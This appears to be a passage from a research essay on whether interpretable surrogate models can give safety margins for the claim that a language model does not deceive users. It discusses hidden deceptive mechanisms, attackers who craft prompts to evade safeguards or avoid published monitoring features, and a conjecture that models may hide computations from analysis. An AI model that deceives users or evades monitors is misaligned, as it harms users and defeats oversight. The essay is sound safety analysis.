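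Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the surrogate works the same way as the original by changing the same features in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew much larger over more layers. The method also does not explain attention. When Haiku picked option B in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the surrogate showed how the letter B reached the answer, but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

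### Training a readable model from scratch

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that did it well while every other neuron was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models of similar ability. The circuit that closes a piece of quoted text needs only nine connections. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the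 end of the text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted one by one.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so they are unlikely to replace the most capable models, but they might still serve as surrogates. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models together with "bridges", which translate between the internal states of a sparse model and a dense one. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as ones involving deception,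 and using it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

### Fidelity figures from 2026

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher agreement rate than 50 percent. Its replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7 percent of the time. The test used 50 prompts for each stage of a memory task, so it is much narrower than Anthropic's, and the two rates aren't directly comparable. Even at 98.7 percent, the two models would choose the same tokens throughout a 200-token answer only 7 percent of the time, if disagreements are independent.

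*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) tested its surrogate on 5 million tokens from a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. Replacing only some layers always changed the output less than replacing all of them, so internal errors did not build up beyond what was visible in the final output. This result depended on a part of the training that made original and replaced layers work together. Without it, internal states still matched closely, but models with both original and replaced layers produced outputs much further from the original's.

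The ranking of surrogates can also depend on the measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, roughly 50 per token, and added a simple learned correction. Transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately, but the models built from neurons made predictions closer to those of the original model. Some of what transcoders reproduce evidently has little effect on the model's predictions.

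All these figures describe inputs similar to those the researchers tested, and they may not hold for others. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match opening and closing brackets, then simplified the part of the attention calculation that determines how much weight each token gets. With as few as four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, it often differed from the original, which was still almost perfect.

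Another simplification, which limited attention to one token, erred in the opposite direction by doing slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. A surrogate can therefore understate or overstate what the original can do in new conditions. Understating a dangerous ability is the unsafe error, and these experiments give no general rule for predicting which error will occur.

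### Six quantities that might carry the margin

Suppose a company wants to use a surrogate of its customer-service model to show that the original doesn't deceive customers. A quantity useful for applying a margin would have a failure threshold, a known safe direction for errors, a bound on those errors, and a clear link to harm.

| Quantity | Failure threshold | Safe direction | Error bound | Link to harm |
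|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss gap | None | Unknown | For the average only | Very weak |
| Divergence per output | Follows from a permitted probability | Unknown, but analysts can assume the worst | Not for all inputs | Good for short answers |
| Lead of the top output score | Zero | Known if the true answer is known | For very small networks | Good for yes-or-no questions |
| Size of unexplained activations | None | Unknown | Exact, for one prompt at a time | Weak |
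| Distance to an input that changes behaviour | Zero | Known, but searches err on the unsafe side | For small sets of inputs | Depends on what users write |
| Failure rate | Set by agreement | Known | For sampled uses | Direct |

A language model's loss is the average negative log of the probability it assigns to the actual next token. If the original's loss is 2.00 and the surrogate's is 2.05, the gap is 0.05. Suppose the original has a deceptive behavior that affects 1 token in 10,000 and that the surrogate lacks, so the surrogate's loss on those tokens is 5 higher. This adds only 0.0005 to its average loss, a hundredth of the gap. Even a gap of zero would be weak evidence that the surrogate matches the original, since two models can predict text equally well and make different mistakes.

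Divergence compares the two models' probabilities directly. The usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the probabilities are identical. If it is *D* for some input, the probabilities that the models give to any set of outputs differ by at most √(*D*/2) (Pinsker's inequality), which is 0.1 when *D* = 0.02. In that case, if the surrogate gives a false answer with a probability of 1 percent, the original's probability could be as high as 11 percent. A company that permits 12 percent would have a margin of one percentage point.

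This works for one-token answers, but divergences add up over longer answers. At 0.02 per token, the total for 200 tokens can reach 4, and the formula gives a limit above 1, which is no use because a difference in probability can never exceed 1. To keep the difference below one percentage point over 200 tokens, the divergence would have to stay below about one in a million for every token the original might write. Researchers usually report an average over prompts instead, which limits only how often large divergences occur.

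The lead of the top output score has a natural threshold at zero, where the top answer changes. If a customer asks whether the call is recorded and "Yes" leads "No" by 3 in the surrogate, then by the 2*e* rule, score errors of up to 1 could shrink the original's lead to 1 but couldn't reverse the order. Many systems, however, choose their words at random according to the model's probabilities. With a lead of 1 and no other possible answers, such a system would say "No" 27 percent of the time. The analyst also has to know which answer is true, because a large lead for a false answer makes deception more certain.

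A margin could be applied to the unexplained part of the activations, which researchers can measure exactly on any prompt by running the original model. In the largest transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 percent for Haiku. No particular percentage marks the point where deception becomes possible. If the internal state has a length of 10 and the surrogate misses a piece of length 1, that piece is 1 percent of the squared length. A later layer might multiply it by 20 and reverse the answer, while a missing piece three times as long might have no effect. This is a practical concern, since in the neuron-based surrogates of Shabalin and Piotrowski, the larger reconstruction error went with the more accurate predictions.

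Gao and colleagues provide a good example of the distance to an input that changes behaviour. One of their sparse models determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. They realised from the circuit that a long list would dilute the signal, and the model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. As an illustration with invented numbers, if the signal is 2/*n* after *n* tokens and the model needs a signal of at least 0.05, it works up to 40 tokens, so a list of 25 tokens has a margin of 15 tokens.

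Deception has no such obvious unit. Changing one word of a prompt may matter more than adding a thousand, and a customer can easily paste in a long document. Searches also err on the unsafe side, because they can overestimate the distance to the nearest harmful prompt. If the company finds a harmful prompt 12 edits away from an ordinary one, another may be closer. Safety requires a lower bound on the distance, which only a proof can supply. Ladner and Althoff checked sets of reworded sentences in this way for single layers of GPT-2.

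The failure rate, here the share of conversations in which the original deceives a customer, has the clearest link to harm. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) lists the levels that engineers use for safety-critical systems. The strictest allows between 1 failure in 10,000 demands and 1 in 100,000. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 conversations without a deception would support a limit of 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. If human or automated checks catch only 80 percent of deceptions, the company needs 37,500 conversations.

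The surrogate adds nothing to this calculation. The original's failure rate can't exceed the surrogate's rate plus the share of conversations in which only the original deceives. If the surrogate never deceives, the company can find that share only by checking the original's conversations, and that check already gives the original's failure rate. Testers could use a surrogate to decide where to look, or to prove something about inputs that nobody has time to test.

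### Why absence has no scale

None of the six quantities measures what the company set out to claim. A surrogate either contains a mechanism for deceiving users or it doesn't, so the claim can't be true by a margin. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also rejects the inference from the surrogate to the original. Two networks can produce the same outputs through different computations, so a mechanism missing from one may be present in the other.

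A margin might be applied to coverage, the share of a model's computations that researchers have examined. In a hypothetical example from the survey, researchers examine 30 percent of a model's computations and find no deception circuit, but the circuit is somewhere in the other 70 percent. Examining 95 percent would make a miss less likely if the circuit could be anywhere, although the last 5 percent may still contain a complete mechanism.

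The cut-off for ignoring small effects matters too. If researchers skip every feature that contributes less than 1 percent to an answer, they will miss a mechanism made up of 200 features that contribute 0.1 percent each and together account for a fifth of the answer. Feature labels can also mislead. Barez and colleagues point out that a feature with a harmless description can still contribute to deception.

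A search's results also depend on the prompts. The diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues draw for each prompt normally show only active features, so a mechanism that responds to a particular phrase won't appear unless the prompt includes that phrase. The diagrams also normally leave out inactive features that can be important, such as Haiku's "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name.

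Even the random starting point of training affects which features a surrogate learns. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of several sizes and checked which features had a close match in a second training run. The matched features accounted for 30 percent of all activations in the smallest transcoder, which had about 32,000 features, and 14 percent in the largest, which had a million. Most of the matched features corresponded to single neurons in the original model. Searching two equally good surrogates for deception features could therefore give different results.

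Barez and colleagues recommend stating what a search covered. For example, researchers could report that they found no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10 percent of attribution scores, which measure influence on the output. Such a report is more honest than claiming that no deception circuit exists, but it still provides no margin.

### Restating the claim so that it can hold a margin

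Inspectors who look for cracks in metal have a similar problem, since they can't prove that a part has no cracks. They can state the length of the smallest crack their method reliably detects. The margin is the difference between that length and the length at which a crack becomes dangerous.

The company could do the same with the size of a mechanism's effect. It would claim that no mechanism in the model raises the probability of a false answer by more than, say, 1 percentage point on a stated set of questions. To find out what its search can detect, it could train deceptive mechanisms of different strengths into copies of the model and count how many the search finds. Barez and colleagues describe earlier work that detected planted behaviour from a model's activations after standard tests had missed it. If the search found all of 59 planted mechanisms with an effect of 1 percentage point,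 the company could be 95 percent confident that it finds at least 95 percent of mechanisms like them. A mechanism that arose in ordinary training might be harder to find, and tests on planted mechanisms would not show whether it is.

The company could also drop the word "mechanism" and make a claim about answers. Take a set of questions with two possible answers, where the true one is known. Let *L* be the true answer's score minus the false one's. If the model has to choose between the two, the probability of the false answer is

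1/(1 + *e*ᴸ),

where *e* is the constant 2.718. For a permitted probability of 1 in 1,000, *L* must be at least 6.9, and this is the failure threshold.

If the surrogate's *L* is at least 8 for every question in the set and never more than 1 too high, the original's *L* is at least 7 and its probability of a false answer is at most 0.09 percent, which meets the limit. If the surrogate's *L* can be 2 too high, the original's could be as low as 6 and the probability as high as 0.25 percent, so the margin is too small. *L* meets three of the four requirements, since it has a threshold, errors that understate it are conservative, and the harm is a false answer to a customer.

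For a language model of useful size, nobody can yet prove that the surrogate is never more than 1 too high, because allowances for error compound from layer to layer. If the set has only a few thousand questions, the company can run the original on all of them and doesn't need a surrogate.

It would also be hard to reach a score difference of 8 with today's readable circuits. Gao and colleagues usually shrank their circuits until the loss on a task was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 percent for the right answer, or an *L* of 1.8. They can make circuits as accurate as they like by keeping more connections, but this makes the circuits harder to read.

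The restated claim is much narrower than the original. A model can mislead a customer without giving a false answer, for example by leaving out a fee or changing the subject. Each way of misleading would need its own measure and threshold, just as each way a steel part can fail needs its own margin.

### When users look for the errors

Most engineering margins assume that the load doesn't depend on where the design is weak. The gusts that hit a wing, for example, don't depend on which joint is weakest. Partial exceptions include drivers who brake later because they have better brakes, and optimisers that favour designs whose stress the surrogate underestimates. The assumption doesn't hold for language models, because some users deliberately search for prompts that get past the safeguards.

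Suppose that on 10 of a million equally likely prompts, the original model deceives the user but the surrogate does not. The failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of a limit of 1 in 10,000. Then somebody finds one of the ten prompts and posts it online, and 1 percent of users copy it. The failure rate rises a thousandfold, to about 1 in 100, although neither the model nor the surrogate has changed. Aircraft wings don't have this problem, because a gust that breaks one wing doesn't make later gusts stronger.

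Surrogates may also be least accurate on the prompts that attackers write. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software with scrambled letters and mixed capitals. The model refused, but they couldn't use the surrogate to explain why, because nearly all of what it showed for the scrambled words was error terms. They attribute this to how unlike typical text the prompt was. We can't tell from one prompt how common the problem is, but attackers have a reason to write unusual text, and a margin based on ordinary prompts would not allow for that.

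A readable surrogate can also help an attacker, as when the bracket-counting circuit revealed which lists would cause a failure. Barez and colleagues warn that if developers publish the features they use for monitoring, attackers can write prompts that don't activate them.

The survey raises the possibility that capable models will learn to store information in forms that resist analysis, for instance by spreading a computation over many components. This is a conjecture, but it would undermine any argument based on how much of the computation the surrogate explains. If the surrogate leaves 5 percent unexplained and a mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance of missing it is 5 percent. But if developers repeatedly train away whatever deception they can see in the surrogate, the mechanisms that remain are more likely to be in the unexplained part, and the chance of missing one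 could be close to 100 percent with the same coverage.

A worst-case bound would hold against hostile users as well as ordinary ones, provided their prompts belong to the set the bound covers. The company would need a filter to reject every other prompt, and attackers would try to get past the filter too. Safety engineers have often left attacks to security specialists. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite efforts to combine them. A claim that a model doesn't deceive users probably needs both safety and security arguments.

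### Specification, understanding and narrow tasks

Some engineers do design for hostile conditions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, worked as a physicist at an engineering company whose projects included guidance systems for nuclear missiles. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes writes that the engineers on those projects knew exactly what the device was supposed to do and which conditions it would meet, including any adversaries. They also understood it well enough to calculate its performance from the tolerances of its components. They compared those calculations with detailed test measurements, which could reveal effects the calculations had left out.

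Byrnes's colleagues used this approach for part of the Parker Solar Probe, which worked in the Sun's outer atmosphere although nobody could test it there first. In this account, the size of a margin comes from a model that already predicts the device's behaviour well, so the margin doesn't replace that model.

Byrnes uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that could found and run an innovative company on its own. According to him, nobody can write a comparable specification for AGI, because much of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of. Listing prohibitions, such as "Do not deceive users", doesn't solve the problem. An AI that follows only the letter of the list will find loopholes. If it follows the spirit, a single rule against doing bad things would be enough, but nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI obeys that rule.

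Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called it a serious mistake for AI safety researchers to reject the safety practices of other fields. But Byrnes regards them as the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time. They disagree about whether anyone understands AI well enough to apply those practices.

A reader replied that robust methods could still be useful for narrower tasks. For example, developers might ensure that a single run of a language model resists certain kinds of hacking 99.99 percent of the time, just as vehicle engineers make cars safer without solving every problem that cars cause. Byrnes compared this to testing a car at under 10 kilometres per hour on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. A car that is 99.99 percent reliable on the track may be useless in the rain, and engineers could predict that only if they understood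 the car deeply.

Khlaaf and Myers West point out that regulators certify a particular type of aircraft under particular requirements, and that no standard assessment exists for a "generic" vehicle. They therefore criticise AI developers for promising that a model won't undermine safety measures without giving a number or defining the terms. On this view, engineers can assess only narrow claims, but a successful assessment does not carry over to other uses.

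The quotation-mark circuit comes close to Byrnes's standard for one very small task. The right answer is clear, the inputs are a defined kind of Python code, and researchers can follow all nine connections. Gao and colleagues used their understanding of the bracket counter to predict failures on inputs outside the original task. A developer could use the same knowledge to limit the model to lists short enough to keep the signal above its threshold, with a margin measured in tokens.

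The reply to Byrnes is convincing when someone can restrict the inputs, state the right answer and explain how the model gets from those inputs to that answer. A customer-service model that answers a fixed list of yes-or-no questions might eventually meet these conditions. An assistant that negotiates, writes and plans for months would not, because its developers can't list the situations in which it might deceive someone.

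Even if a model is 99.99 percent reliable per run on a narrow task, an agent that calls it 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure, if failures are independent. Another reader suggested combining many AI systems so that the reliable ones compensate for the others. That works only if the systems fail independently, and copies of one model may share the same faults, as the four copies of the program at Sizewell B did.

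Even for a narrow task, one good set of measurements would not be enough. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they don't crash when tested. A safety case should therefore cover a system from design to retirement. If the company retrained its customer-service model, it would have to measure the surrogate's errors again, because the old bound would apply only to the previous model.
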